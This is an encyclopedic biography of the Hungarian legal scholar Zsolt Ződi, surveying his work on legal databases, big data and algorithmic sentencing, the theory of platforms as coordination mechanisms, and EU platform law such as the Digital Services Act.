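# Zsolt Ződi: Hungarian scholar of information law, platform regulation and AI

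## Legal training, publishing and a doctorate on legal databases, 1991–2013

Zsolt Ződi (born 1967) is a Hungarian lawyer who studies how the law deals with computers, internet platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). He is a research professor at the Institute of the Information Society of the Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest. His curriculum vitae on the university's website, *Zsolt Ződi*, lists four research areas: the legal theory of the information society, the regulation of internet platforms, the regulation of AI, and "LegalTech", the use of technology in lawyers' work. He sits on the editorial boards of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* and of the Hungarian journals *Magyar Jog* ("Hungarian Law"), *Gazdaság és Jog* ("Economy and Law") and *In Medias Res*. He is also president of the IT section of the Hungarian Lawyers' Association and Hungarian ambassador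 of the European Legal Technology Association, according to the university's March 2026 news item *Research professor at the Institute of the Information Society awarded doctorate*.

### From the university to the database business

Ződi earned his law degree at the University of Miskolc in 1991 and passed the bar examination a year later. From 1991 to 1996 he was an assistant professor in Miskolc's Department of Legal Theory and Legal Sociology. He then moved to the legal publisher now called Wolters Kluwer Hungary, where he rose from editor to publishing director and stayed until 2010. In 2006 he also earned a master's degree in codification, the drafting of statutes, at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. From 2010 to 2013 he was publishing director at Opten Informatics.

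In his doctoral thesis, *Jogi adatbázisok és jogi forráskutatás* ("Legal databases and legal research"), Ződi (2011) recalls fifteen years at the first of these firms, then known as CompLex and the largest distributor of legal databases in Hungary. He was one of its directors for ten of those years. His main product was its database, Complex Jogtár, and for several years he and a colleague, László Jablonszky, were responsible for development decisions on it. The hard part of such a product in Hungary was keeping track of changes to the law, because statutes changed constantly and lawyers needed the current text and often the text in force on a past date.

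His biographies differ on when he left legal publishing. Portfolio's *dr. Zsolt Ződi*, a conference speaker's profile, places him in legal publishing and legal IT until 2018, as a publishing director and consultant, but his curriculum vitae lists only research and university posts after 2013. Both can be right, since Opten was his last post in publishing and he probably kept consulting alongside his academic work.

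He took his PhD late, in 2012, at the University of Pécs. In Hungary the PhD is the first of three steps. The second is habilitation, in which a university examines whether an established scholar is fit to teach at a professor's level. Ződi passed it in 2021. The third is the title of Doctor of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, which he earned in 2026. The Academy awards it, based on a further thesis, to scholars who have produced original results since their earlier degree and are recognised by leading colleagues in Hungary and abroad.

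Ződi wrote his PhD on legal informatics, the study of how computers store, search and process law. The short summary accompanying his thesis, also titled *Jogi adatbázisok és jogi forráskutatás*, distinguishes this field from information law, the rules that govern computers and data. Lawyers write about information law, which had a settled list of topics by the 1960s and 1970s, while legal informatics was mostly the work of engineers. Databases of legal texts were a small part of legal informatics. Ződi chose to study them because nobody had published anything on them in Hungarian, and because he thought that building a legal database was more a lawyer's job than a programmer's.

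### Three kinds of knowledge

In his thesis, subtitled "Machines in the law" and supervised by Zsolt György Balogh, Ződi asks what a computer can do for a lawyer preparing a case. American law schools teach this preparation as a subject called "legal research", but in continental Europe it hardly had a name. Lawyers there "prepared" or "looked things up", and theorists wrote about how judges apply the law.

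To work out which parts of legal work a machine can do, Ződi uses a distinction that Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher of interpretation, took from Aristotle. *Episteme* is scientific knowledge of things that cannot be otherwise, with mathematics as its model. *Techne* is the craftsman's knowledge of how to make something, a sequence of steps that one can learn and forget. *Phronesis* is practical moral judgement, the ability to apply general rules wisely to a particular situation. Gadamer counted legal knowledge as phronesis, but Ződi thinks modern legal work mixes all three and that a computer helps with each in a different way.

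Science enters the law at isolated points. A chemical counts as an illegal drug if its formula is on a list, so a laboratory result can decide whether someone goes to prison. A small change to the molecule takes it off the list. When a court appoints an expert, the judge picks one narrow question from the case and the expert answers it by scientific methods, usually with a yes or a no. The answer is then put into legal terms and used in the proceedings. Computers do calculations and match samples at these points without being involved in the rest of the case.

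Computers do best at techne. Court procedure and official forms consist of fixed steps with a limited number of choices at each, and programmers can turn them into software almost unchanged. Hungary could by then register a company electronically within an hour, though Ződi wonders in passing whether that had made anyone's life better. Most lawyers regard phronesis as their real work, and there the computer offered only the searchable database of texts, which Ződi calls a seemingly meagre aid.

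### Why America was ready

Computers were first used for legal texts in the United States. The obvious reason is the number of judgments there, but Ződi argues that it also happened because commercial publishers had already turned American law into a database on paper.

John West was a travelling salesman for a bookseller, and his lawyer customers complained about the work of collecting judgments. In 1876 he founded a firm that came to publish every judgment instead of a selection, and to process them all in the same way. By the 1910s forty lawyers worked in its editorial office, following a 125-page manual. Some summarised the rules in each judgment, some assigned subject headings, and others made the tables and indexes. Four senior editors approved the result. Each rule got a place in a numbered scheme that branched from seven broad categories into more than 80,000 end points. Unusual arguments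 that didn't fit the scheme were reworded to fit. Frank Shepard's tables, a separate product, showed whether later courts had followed a judgment, overruled it or declined to apply it because the facts differed.

Continental lawyers had ordered their law in other ways. Medieval scholars wrote notes around the Roman texts so that students could learn them. In the nineteenth century, German jurists such as Georg Friedrich Puchta arranged legal concepts in a pyramid, each depending on those above it. This kind of order works only for a reader who understands the concepts, which is why the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor later failed to turn Puchta's pyramid into an algorithm.

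European governments nevertheless paid for imitations of the American systems. Some 28 were running in the mid-1970s, and by 2011 Ződi knew of two still running, Italy's Italgiure and Germany's Juris. Their designers had missed the local problem, which was that statutes kept changing. Publishers already handled this on paper with loose-leaf binders, whose pages subscribers swapped as the law changed. The Hungarian government ordered a national system in the early 1980s but never got one. In Hungary, the Czech lands and Poland, the systems that succeeded were CD-ROMs, which small software firms produced in the 1990s from the files for such binders. Ződi joined this trade in 1996.

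His own account of the history complicates the American half of the argument. Lexis, which opened the market in 1973, did not use West's classification scheme, because the Ohio bar association, which had commissioned its forerunner, had asked for a full-text search system without an editors' index. West, anxious to protect its printed books, at first put only its summaries online, nearly lost the market and switched to full text in 1976. The publishers may therefore have helped computerization more by supplying a complete and uniform body of text than by classifying it. England had a similar mass of precedents that nobody put in order, and Ződi concludes from this that the volume of material and the size of the market mattered as well as the character of the legal system.

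### The science of law that became a search engine

A more ambitious plan developed alongside the publishers' work. In 1949 the American lawyer Lee Loevinger proposed replacing jurisprudence, which he dismissed as speculation, with "jurimetrics", the scientific investigation of legal problems. "Why should not a machine be constructed to decide lawsuits?" he asked. His programme had nine items, covering subjects such as lying witnesses, inconsistent judges and unstable marriages. The storage of legal records was only part of one item. But when a committee of the American Bar Association founded a journal in 1959, its contributors wrote mostly about how to find documents. Loevinger protested that putting the old concepts on a machine would not improve them, but then went along half-heartedly.

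Ződi attributes the failure partly to the programme itself. Loevinger wanted both statistics, which describe large numbers of cases, and a formal language exact enough to settle each case, but he never explained how the two fitted together. The examples meant to prove that law was computable were artificial. One concerned a theft from a bank whose doors had electric bells and signals, so the facts could be reduced to numbers. In an ordinary dispute, the court receives the facts as somebody's account of them. Judges also write with later cases in mind and choose their words to steer the lower courts, which an analysis of facts and outcomes leaves out. Lawyers, too, never accepted scientific method as a general part of their reasoning. They allow science only in limited, controlled ways, such as through court-appointed experts.

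Storing texts required none of this. John Horty, a professor in Pittsburgh, had to find every use of the phrase "retarded child" in the statutes so that legislators could replace it with a kinder one. He had students read through the material more than once before he decided to have all of it typed in and every word indexed. In Ohio, a demonstration search on the forerunner of Lexis took four hours, but the lawyer who had set the question was still impressed because his team had spent weeks on it.

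### From a client's story to a written claim

Ződi uses the hermeneutic circle to explain why finding words helps people decide a case. This old doctrine holds that a reader understands the parts of a text from the whole and the whole from the parts. Gadamer stressed that readers also bring expectations and prior knowledge, which they correct as they go. German legal theorists such as Wolfgang Fikentscher found a further circle in legal work. Lawyers describe the case in the vocabulary of the rules and interpret the rules with the case in view, going back and forth until the two fit.

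According to Ződi, translation moves this process forward. He takes the idea from the Hungarian legal theorist Miklós Szabó, who describes law as a series of translations from one text into another. Most of these stay within one language, such as from everyday speech into legal speech. A computer search adds a translation between sign systems, from words into machine code. The versions remain equivalent because the people involved share a picture of what happened, which they build and keep adjusting in language.

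In an invented example of this chain, a woman tells her lawyer that she bought a car from a neighbour, that the gearbox broke two weeks later and that the neighbour refuses to discuss it. The lawyer treats the neighbour as a seller, the woman as a buyer, the money as a purchase price and the broken gearbox as a defect present at delivery. This choice limits the later steps, because other provisions would apply to deliberate deceit. The lawyer then reduces the case to a few search terms, such as "used car", "hidden defect" and "seller". The software converts them into code, looks them up in its index and lists the documents it finds. Most are useless, but in one judgment the court asked whether the buyer could have noticed the fault. The lawyer therefore asks the client about the test drive, and her answer changes both the case and the next search. Finally, the lawyer works passages from the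 statute and the judgment into a written claim. If the neighbour replies that he mentioned the gearbox before the sale, the lawyer has to go through the process again.

The search works only because editors have done some translating beforehand. They have divided the documents into sections, written summaries, added subject words and dates, and linked each judgment to the provisions it applies. Ződi describes this as human knowledge locked into the database as rules, dormant until a lawyer reads it.

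The idea that Ződi himself presented as new is that every act of legal interpretation takes place in a field of force with five poles:

- the interpreter's prior knowledge;
- the interpreter's role in the proceedings;
- the direction of the hoped-for solution;
- what the other participants do and say;
- the authoritative texts.

In the case of the car, the buyer's lawyer and the judge may read the same judgment on their screens differently, because the lawyer is looking for a refund and the judge is not. Legal theorists had tended to explain disagreement by vague wording or by the distinction between easy and hard cases. Ződi's scheme includes the people involved. The computer reproduces only the texts, which are one of the scheme's five poles.

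### Signs without meaning

Ződi illustrates the difference between machine processing and human understanding with the CAPTCHA, the box of distorted letters that websites show to keep out automated programs. Programs could generate these puzzles but, at the time, could not solve them. He explains that a machine attaches a rule to a physical mark (if this pattern occurs, do that), whereas a person attaches a meaning, drawing on everything he or she already knows. We recognise a crooked "o" partly from the word around it, and we take a 7 for a route on a bus and for a player on a football shirt. "The machine has no world", he writes (in translation). A program that warns of a missing attachment seems to understand the message, but it has only compared strings of characters with stored lists.

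This example is out of date, because programs that learn from data, instead of following the fixed rules the thesis describes, can now read distorted letters. But Ződi argued that a computer would never understand anything, and did not rule out that one would someday imitate thinking well enough to deceive people completely. Computers have become much better at this imitation since 2011. His claim about understanding does not depend on performance, so it cannot be settled by whether machines can solve a particular puzzle.

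Ződi, a former database director, also did not believe that legal databases had improved the law. He wrote in a footnote that if the aim is social peace and a just settlement, the quantity of texts the parties cite makes no difference. He argued that computers had increased this quantity and drawn lawyers into a "cognitive competition" in which each side must cite more because the other side can.

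Gondolat published the thesis as a book in 2012. About a decade later, in *Bevezetés* ("Introduction"), the opening chapter of a volume on legal technologies, Ződi drew the boundary between the work of lawyers and machines differently. He was answering Richard Susskind, the best-known writer on the subject, who expects lawyers in their present form to disappear as candle-makers and wheelwrights did. Ződi objects that those trades each made one product, while law does several jobs. He thinks machines may replace lawyers altogether in work meant to prevent trouble, such as standard contracts, warnings and compliance procedures. Where a court has to respond to a wrong already done, he expects machines to remain assistants for the foreseeable future, because establishing what happened requires common sense and prior knowledge that he thinks no machine will soon be able to imitate.

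## University posts, big data and the book on platforms and robots, 2013–2019

Ződi was a researcher at the Institute for Legal Studies of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in Budapest from 2013 to 2018. His curriculum vitae from Ludovika University of Public Service lists two associate professorships. The first, from 2014 to 2016, was in Miskolc, in the department where he had started in 1991. The second, from 2016 to 2019, was in the Department of Infocommunication at the business school of Corvinus University of Budapest.

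### Counting what judges cite

His first large study as a researcher used court judgments, the material he had sold as a publisher. In 2012, while still at Opten, he joined a small group of lawyers and IT experts who analysed the judgments on the Hungarian courts' central website. Unlike English and American judges, Hungarian judges did not have to follow earlier decisions, so it was unclear why they cited them. Ződi explained in the conference abstract *Citations and the Quality of Reasoning* that the group wanted to know how far Hungarian courts treated earlier cases as precedents.

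He gave the figures later, in *Jog és jogtudomány a Big Data korában* ("Law and legal scholarship in the age of big data", 2017). The group recorded details of 61,500 judgments, such as the court, year, judge and subject. They counted 41,678 references to earlier cases in 19,933 of the judgments, about a third of the total. The data would have fitted into an Excel table, and Ződi called it "small data", but no earlier study had covered every judgment the Hungarian courts had published.

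Almost every measure showed citations of earlier cases increasing, which suggested that Hungary was moving towards a system of precedent. The researchers then read a random sample of judgments and found no such change. Lawyers in precedent systems carefully compare the facts of the old case with those of the new one, but the Hungarian judges did not. In asylum cases, the apparent use of precedent came from standard passages that the courts repeated from one judgment to the next. Ződi (2015) concluded in *Citations of Previous Decisions and the Quality of Judicial Reasoning* that judges cited more cases, but their reasoning remained formalistic and centred on statutes. He drew the general lesson that counts alone can mislead, so somebody always has to read a sample of the texts as well.

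The reading also revealed arguments that judges used repeatedly although no statute contained them. Ződi called this shared stock of assumptions "folk dogmatics". Legal dogmatics, or doctrine, is the traditional scholarship that interprets and orders legal concepts. In a chapter on the subject, Ződi argued that doctrine can be scientific but that the folk version certainly was not. The finding gives some support to his doctoral thesis, which named the interpreter's prior knowledge as one of the influences on every legal interpretation.

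### Predictions that nobody can justify

In the 2017 article and an English counterpart, *Law and Legal Science in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Ződi moved on to data on a much larger scale, such as the records that phones, search engines, cash registers and road cameras constantly produce. He thought it mattered for the law that companies use such data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, and that they can make predictions from it. His main example was the American retailer Target, which used an algorithm to work out from shopping habits that a sixteen-year-old was pregnant. Target sent her a catalogue of baby goods, which her father opened.

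Data protection law relies on consent and on a purpose fixed in advance. Ződi argued that neither works well for big data, because nobody can keep track of all the data they generate, and companies often think of the most valuable uses only later. If regulators enforced the old principles strictly, they would remove most of what makes the data valuable. In his view, the risks of big data and its economic value both come from its power to predict.

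He was therefore sceptical of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. It gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and a right to information about the logic behind such decisions. The European Commission expected strict rules to increase trust in services and thereby create business. Ződi suspected that the rules would instead discourage companies from starting those services. But he admitted that there was little evidence about how well the predictions worked, and that the Target case might be an isolated accident. These doubts weaken both the alarm about big data and the hopes for it, and he advised caution in designing new rules.

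Several readers told him that most of the problems he described also arise in ordinary statistics. He agreed that the mathematics was much the same, but replied that data was now produced continuously and without a plan, that it covered far more of life, and that many private organisations could collect and analyse it.

The more original part of the articles is about how to justify decisions based on such predictions. Ződi imagines a finding that black-haired men of thirty who are 190 centimetres tall and take size 46 shoes are very likely to commit violent crimes. The police could not lock these men up but would be tempted to watch them, and would then have to explain why a man's shoe size was a reason for watching him. Ződi says that since the Enlightenment people have held that they are responsible only for what they can change. Banks and insurers already depart from this principle. A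 twenty-year-old who drives his sports car slowly still pays the riskiest group's premium, and banks don't tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

He then asks why courts should not use algorithms to set prison sentences, given how much human judges differ. He expects two consequences, the first being that hidden choices would become visible. A sentence is meant to keep the offender from reoffending and to deter others, and the data might show that a very light punishment is enough for the first purpose while the second needs a heavy one. A programmer would have to put a number on the balance between the two, which a judge can leave vague.

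The other consequence is that sentences might become less uniform, although people tend to expect the opposite because every court would run the same program. An algorithm can take account of far more circumstances than a judge, so two cases that look alike to a person may come out differently. Justice requires judges to treat like cases alike and also to respond to what is unique in each. Software that pushed the second requirement to its limit would produce results nobody could explain in ordinary moral terms. The only justification left might be that the method works in the overwhelming majority of cases. Ződi found this unacceptable for the time being, though he thought people might get used to it, as they had got used to deferring to scientific experts.

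### Data for lawyers and for scholars

Lawyers in the United States were already using such tools. Lex Machina, which began as a project at Stanford University in 2008, and its competitor Ravel, founded by Stanford students, extracted data from court documents to find patterns. Ravel's "Judge Analyzer" listed the cases, rules and phrases that a particular judge preferred to cite. Ződi pointed out the underlying assumption that a lawyer who argues in the judge's favourite terms is more likely to win. This is far from obvious in continental Europe, where the quality of the reasoning often doesn't decide a case. A table of successful lawyers can also mislead, because some may win often only because they take cases that look safe.

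His example from legal scholarship was the study of how medical malpractice cases have changed. A doctrinal scholar reads the leading judgments of the higher courts and analyses their concepts. An empirical researcher may send questionnaires to lawyers and judges, and a statistician will want a representative sample. With big data, privacy problems aside, a researcher could process every court file and hospital record. This reverses the usual order of research, because the data exists before anyone has a question and the researcher has to find an explanation afterwards.

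Ződi did not think big data research would replace legal doctrine. "Judge" and "malpractice" are legal concepts, so a researcher who counts malpractice cases has already relied on doctrine to define them. He expected the data to show scholars how courts actually use legal concepts. In a table comparing the methods, he rated predictions from big data research as more reliable than those from representative samples. This rating is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same article about how little evidence there was. His own citation study also gives reason to doubt it, because a complete set of documents there had suggested a trend that was not real.

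### Why plain words are not enough

Ződi's article *The limits of plain legal language* also questions a technical solution to a legal problem. His curriculum vitae dates it to 2018, but Cambridge University Press published it in September 2019. Ződi (2019) notes that governments have been promising statutes in plain language for decades, yet laws keep getting more complicated. Campaigners for plain language treat this as a problem of style that shorter sentences and familiar words can solve. Ződi cites two studies of large collections of text as evidence that vocabulary and grammar do not by themselves explain why people fail to understand the law. Some of the most serious difficulties arise with texts whose language is very simple.

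Ződi distinguishes three situations in which people need to understand a legal text: going through a procedure, solving a legal problem and complying with rules. Comprehension fails differently in each, so no single style can fix all three. He puts more weight on two causes of obscure laws than on the usual explanation that drafters must sacrifice clarity to be exact. The first is that law needs interpretation, so a reader who understands every word of a provision may still not know how it applies. The second is that a growing share of law consists of technical rules.

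In his slides *A jog és a szakmai szabályok* ("Law and professional rules"), Ződi divides law into "lawyers' law" and "technical law". Law students mostly learn lawyers' law, which covers private law, criminal law, procedure and the constitution. It permits whatever it does not forbid, and it applies afterwards, when someone has committed a crime or two parties dispute a contract. Technical law, now the larger part of all law, regulates whole sectors in advance to achieve some goal, such as securing tax revenue.

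Food safety is one of his examples. The EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, aims at a high level of protection for human life. Under lawyers' law, a court deals with a bad product after it has made a customer ill. Food safety rules always bind the producer, even if no one has complained, and authorities check compliance.

Most such rules began as the standards of a trade, and producers who ignored them lost business. This worked as long as buyers knew the producers, but it could lead to deaths, and mass production ended that personal contact. States therefore turned the standards of careful professionals into law. The EU went furthest, because it could not have a single market while each country kept its own standards.

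Ződi sees drawbacks to this. A trade can usually do its work well in several ways, but the law prescribes one, which may suit one group in the trade and keep out newcomers such as Uber. Citizens have no real say in the details of accounting or food safety. Small companies, unlike large ones, cannot keep up with the changes. Judges often do not understand the rules, so they appoint an expert, who in effect decides the case.

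The two kinds of law also fit together badly. Under Hungarian contract law, a product that meets the technical standard but doesn't work is defective. Ződi's table has only a row of question marks for a product that works but falls short of the standard. In a case he cites about noise above the permitted standard, a lower court found the defendant's conduct unlawful on that ground alone, but the Supreme Court held that the defendant was not at fault because it had acted in the public interest and followed the town plan and the other regulations.

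### *Platforms, Robots and the Law*

In 2018 Gondolat published Ződi's second book, *Platformok, robotok és a jog* ("Platforms, Robots and the Law"). According to Balázs Bartóki-Gönczy's review of the same title (2018), the book covers big data, platforms and robots, and how each affects legal regulation. Ződi argues that information law can no longer be a separate field, because processors are now embedded in every part of everyday life.

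Ződi begins with the metaphors lawyers use to understand a new technology. They always look first for something similar in the offline world, then apply the rules for that thing. Each metaphor rests on what he calls a narrative, the wider set of concepts and stories people use to make sense of the technology. In the old narrative, the computer was a calculating machine that belonged with science and the scientific management of society, and lawmakers regulated it accordingly. People who thought this way also hoped that the internet would regulate itself and bring grassroots democracy. Towards the end of the 2000s, social networks, search engines and online marketplaces made this picture untenable. In the new narrative, the computer is a medium through which people deal with each other. Rules carried over from the offline world are then no longer enough, and lawmakers need rules written specifically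 for this medium, which in 2018 existed only here and there.

He sorts the resulting legal problems into three groups:

- **Rules that fit.** Copyright infringement and attacks on a person's reputation are unlawful online as they are offline, even if the rules seem unfair or hard to enforce.
- **Rules that need reinterpretation.** Existing concepts such as "media" and "intermediary" seem to apply, but on closer inspection they do not quite. Courts struggled, for example, to decide whether a website that hosts unlawful comments by its readers is only an intermediary.
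- **Cases with no rule.** Here lawyers do not even have a metaphor to start from. Ződi put most questions about AI and robots in this group.

The book centred on the second group. According to the Institute for Legal Studies' announcement, *Platforms, robots and the Law* (2018), the book's main thesis was that regulation was failing largely because the metaphors and narratives behind the traditional concepts were in crisis.

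Ződi divides platforms into two types. Horizontal platforms such as Facebook and Google reach a very broad public and organise large parts of social life. Vertical platforms such as Uber and Airbnb serve one narrower market, usually as an online marketplace. The legal problems of vertical platforms come mostly from their power over the people who use them or work through them, and include unfair market practices, consumer protection and labour law. The division combines two criteria, how many areas of life a platform covers and what people do on it, and a platform can fit one type by the first and the other by the second. Amazon, for example, is a marketplace, but Bartóki-Gönczy counts it as horizontal because of its reach. Ződi later built a more general theory of platforms.

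The chapter on AI covers AI in general, then robots, which have a physical body, and then self-driving cars. Ződi asks whether such cars should be allowed on public roads and whether it makes sense to treat a machine as a person. Self-driving cars needed rules most urgently, and some countries had already introduced such rules, so he could compare actual attempts at regulation. The cars also raise the difficulty he had seen in sentencing by algorithm. In the 2017 articles he mentions the Moral Machine, an online questionnaire from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which asks people whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone, for instance a child or an adult. A human driver has no time to think about this, but the car's designers may have to decide it beforehand.

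### The reviews

Bartóki-Gönczy's friendly review appeared in *In Medias Res*, a journal on whose editorial board Ződi now sits. He calls the book brave, clear and even entertaining, and thinks the three groups of problems are an extremely good basis for putting internet law in order. His reservations are mild. He says that any work on this subject stays current for only a matter of weeks, and that a reader could see the three topics as an arbitrary selection, though he finds them well connected. He also notes that what Ződi says about Facebook and Google does not hold for every horizontal platform. He accepts that the classification as a whole may be disputed, but he values it for starting the dispute and does not say where he would disagree.

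In *Recenzió Ződi Zsolt „Platformok, robotok és a jog" című könyvéről* ("Review of Zsolt Ződi's book 'Platforms, Robots and the Law'"), Dorina Gyetván (2021) considers the division into horizontal and vertical platforms the book's most original contribution. She criticises the chapter on big data, which covers eight dangers to fundamental rights, for including little about what states do with their citizens' data. She accepts this as a reasonable limit for a book about technology, but it is a considerable gap in a discussion of fundamental rights, which primarily protect people against the state. She also finds that the part on the EU's platform policy is mostly descriptive, with little analysis or judgement.

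## Platform law and the Academy doctorate, 2019–2026

In 2019 Ződi moved from Corvinus to the Institute of the Information Society at Ludovika University of Public Service, and in 2021 he passed his habilitation at Eötvös Loránd University. With the legal scholar Bernát Török, he edited three collections of studies for Ludovika's press, on AI regulation (2021), internet platforms (2022) and the social and legal effects of new technologies (2023). Between 2020 and 2023 he also published more than a dozen articles and chapters of his own on platform topics ranging from gig work to Finland's rules for social media.

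This work led to his third book, *Platformjog. Elméletek és hatályos szabályok* ("Platform Law: Theories and Rules in Force", 2023). In his 2018 book he had found that lawyers lacked a suitable concept for services such as Google and Facebook. In the new book he tries to supply one and builds a theory of the law on it.

### The platform beside the market and bureaucracy

The word "platform" got its present meaning when Google's marketing staff borrowed it for YouTube because it sounded positive. In the software industry it had meant a basic program on which other programs run. Ződi thinks a platform is much more than a new kind of web service. He calls it a "coordination mechanism", a term he takes from János Kornai, the Hungarian economist who analysed the socialist economies. Such a mechanism allocates resources and directs what people do. Kornai's three main mechanisms are the market,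 which works through prices and profit; bureaucracy, which works through explicit rules and orders; and ethical coordination, which works through love, respect, recognition and the wish to belong. Ződi adds algorithmic coordination, which works through data and algorithms.

He begins with bureaucracy, which the sociologist Max Weber described as an impersonal, machine-like order that lets people work together towards a set goal. According to the information historian James Beniger, large American companies and the government built up bureaucracy to deal with a crisis of control, partly to restrain the market. Socialist movements then hoped that bureaucracy could replace the market. Ludwig von Mises and later Kornai replied that it could only supplement the market, and Ződi thinks the failure of the planned economies proved them right.

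In the chapter *A platform mint elméleti konstrukció és mint narratív keret* ("The platform as a theoretical construct and a narrative frame", 2022), Ződi compares the new problem of control brought by the internet with the early days of computerized text, which he had studied earlier. People first tried to keep order with indexes made by hand, until machine indexing replaced them, and the same thing happened on the web fifty years later. Territorial jurisdiction and the other boundaries that bureaucracies depend on also weakened or lost their meaning online.

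A marketplace for used cars shows what Ződi means by algorithmic coordination. He uses the example briefly in *A Legal Theory of Platform Law* (2024), an English article that follows the book's ninth chapter. A buyer used to go to the nearest dealer or buy a newspaper with advertisements. Now he or she types in a model and gets a list of cars in an order that algorithms have chosen. All six of the features that Ződi attributes to platforms can be found in such a service:

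1. It turns everything into standard data, including the cars, the buyers and every click. Ződi calls this datafication.
2. It ties its users to itself for a long time and watches them continuously.
3. It uses what it learns to tailor offers and advertisements to each person, which is known as microtargeting.
4. Algorithms run the whole operation, from filtering the advertisements to ranking them.
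5. Everyone uses the same simple forms and screens, which feel familiar but also limit what people can do.
6. Buyers, sellers and advertisers all deal with one another through it, whereas a shop sells in one direction.

The marketplace also reverses a car dealer's usual division of work. It leaves the selling to others, and its main business is the market research and customer care that a dealer may pay other firms to provide.

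Ződi says that the platform only imitates a market. The operator influences both supply and demand by watching the buyers and deciding what they see, although the two seem to meet spontaneously. He says Adam Smith's invisible hand has become quite visible, in the form of data flows and algorithms. This is too strong for used cars, whose sellers still set their own prices. Newspapers and shopkeepers also decided what customers saw first, though they could not arrange the goods differently for each customer.

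Ződi describes platforms' relation to ethical coordination as parasitic, because social media offer substitutes for affection, care and attention to hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers. He thinks bureaucracy is the only mechanism platforms can displace completely, because software can tirelessly process any amount of data under rules of any complexity and, unlike officials, is predictable. That predictability is doubtful. In his 2017 articles on big data, Ződi himself expected sentencing software to treat apparently similar cases differently for reasons nobody could explain.

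The theory is most useful for helping lawmakers decide what to protect. Buyers of used cars once chose from the few cars they happened to know of, and Ződi sees no reason to preserve that ignorance. The new problem is whether algorithms rank the cars fairly and whether buyers can understand the ranking. But sellers should still not know what a buyer has searched for and paid in the past, so the law should let algorithms inform buyers more freely than sellers.

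The theory also gives him a reason for regulating platforms, because it holds that every impersonal mechanism goes wrong if nobody corrects it. Markets drift into monopolies and crises, and bureaucracies expand, serve themselves and act arbitrarily. States gradually developed competition and consumer law to correct markets, and constitutional law to correct bureaucracies. Platforms build up "platform power", which leaves their users extremely vulnerable, but until recently there was no comparable body of law to correct platforms.

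### Why the old rules failed

Until about 2022, platforms came under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 in Europe and section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 in the United States. Legislators wrote both for chat rooms, online noticeboards, newspaper comments and companies that hosted other people's web pages. These services did little more than pass on what users wrote, so the law held the users responsible for it. The services were generally not liable for this content and had no general duty to monitor it.

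European law classed platforms as hosting services too. Ződi gives three reasons why this did not work:

- Platforms are not passive. They select and arrange what users post, mostly by algorithm, which puts them somewhere between storing content and editing it.
- They collect incomparably more data about users than a hosting company or a publisher does, and build profiles from it to target content and advertisements.
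- The larger ones benefit from strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes the service more useful to the others. They have become powerful enough to change the whole structure of public debate.

Courts and national legislators therefore began to make exceptions. In the *Cyando* case, the EU's Court of Justice set out when a platform may be liable for its users' copyright infringements. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, it allowed national courts to order a platform to block content that those courts had already found illegal. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 put further duties on social media companies. Practice in the member states diverged and, in Ződi's view, became increasingly chaotic.

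In other fields the strain showed in very large fines. Competition authorities were used to looking at prices, so they found it hard to define the market for a free service. As a result, the large platforms bought several hundred companies over about fifteen years while most authorities had no say, and Google's share of search rose above 90 per cent. Ződi considered the US government's lawsuit against Google historically important. The case partly concerned the roughly 20 billion dollars a year that Google paid Apple to be the default search engine on its phones. A federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, and in September 2025 it banned exclusive agreements but let Google keep paying for default placement.

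Ződi had already argued in 2017 that consent and a fixed purpose do not suit big data. In the book he traces the problem to the platforms' business. Data protection law assumes that an organisation collects personal data as a side activity, for some administrative or commercial end, but for a platform this is the main activity. The rule that it may collect only the data its purpose requires then has little effect, because the purpose is either the collection itself or so broad that it excludes nothing.

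Ződi finds it hard to defend some labour lawyers' view that a driver who finds passengers through an app is an ordinary on-call worker. Labour law distinguishes employers from employees, but the platform and the customer share the employer's powers and, more importantly, algorithms offer, assign, supervise and grade the work. He prefers more specific rules on automated decisions to broadening the concept of employment.

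### The Digital Services Act and user protection

From 2018 the EU revised its directives on audiovisual media and copyright to take account of platforms, then passed laws specifically for them. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects small firms that depend on platforms, the Digital Markets Act of 2022 restrains anti-competitive practices by the largest companies, and a directive on platform work followed in 2024. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also of 2022, is central to the system because it applies across sectors. The United States has nothing similar. Democrats there think section 230 created an unsafe online world, Republicans think the platforms' own rules threaten free speech, and the bills that Ződi reviews reflect these opposing concerns.

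Ződi finds four characteristics in the new European law, three of which also appear in other modern technology regulation. The law mostly regulates in advance, like the rest of what he elsewhere calls technical law. Under the 2000 directive, a hosting service had to act once it knew of illegal content, whereas the DSA requires it to have a reporting system ready before anyone complains.

The EU also leaves much of the detail to the companies, through industry standards and voluntary codes of conduct. Ződi doubts that this will go smoothly. Lawmakers can leave the details of banking law to bankers because banking had its own professional rules long before the state codified them. Running a platform was never a profession of that kind, and he calls the platform an "empty" mechanism that can coordinate almost anything.

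The third characteristic is behavioural control by code. A contract can forbid a customer to copy a file, but making the file impossible to copy is more effective. The DSA often requires a technical device, such as a recommendation system that users can adjust. Ződi worries that ordinary people cannot read rules built into software and have no say in making them, and that nobody can break them, even for a good reason.

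The feature that he considers unique to platform law is user protection, which he also regards as its final justification. Its tools fall into five areas:

- **Illegal content.** Platforms must provide an easy way to report it and give priority to "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. They must also act against people who repeatedly post clearly illegal content or file unfounded reports.
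- **Contracts.** The terms of service must explain how the platform moderates content, including what algorithms decide and what people review.
- **Accounts and free speech online.** A platform that suspends or excludes a user must give reasons. Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, a business user must get thirty days' notice before termination.
- **Transparent algorithms.** Platforms must state the main parameters by which they recommend or rank things. In the case of the used cars, the seller can find out what puts a car near the top of the list.
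- **Complaints.** Users can complain to the platform itself and can then turn to an outside body for settling disputes.

Much of platform law comes from consumer law, but while consumer law blacklists unfair contract terms, platform law lists what contracts must contain. Most of the duties are therefore procedural. Platforms still largely decide for themselves which speech is intolerable, as long as their rules are clear and users can contest their decisions. The platform work directive is an exception because it also restricts what the algorithms may do, for instance by forbidding them to put undue pressure on workers.

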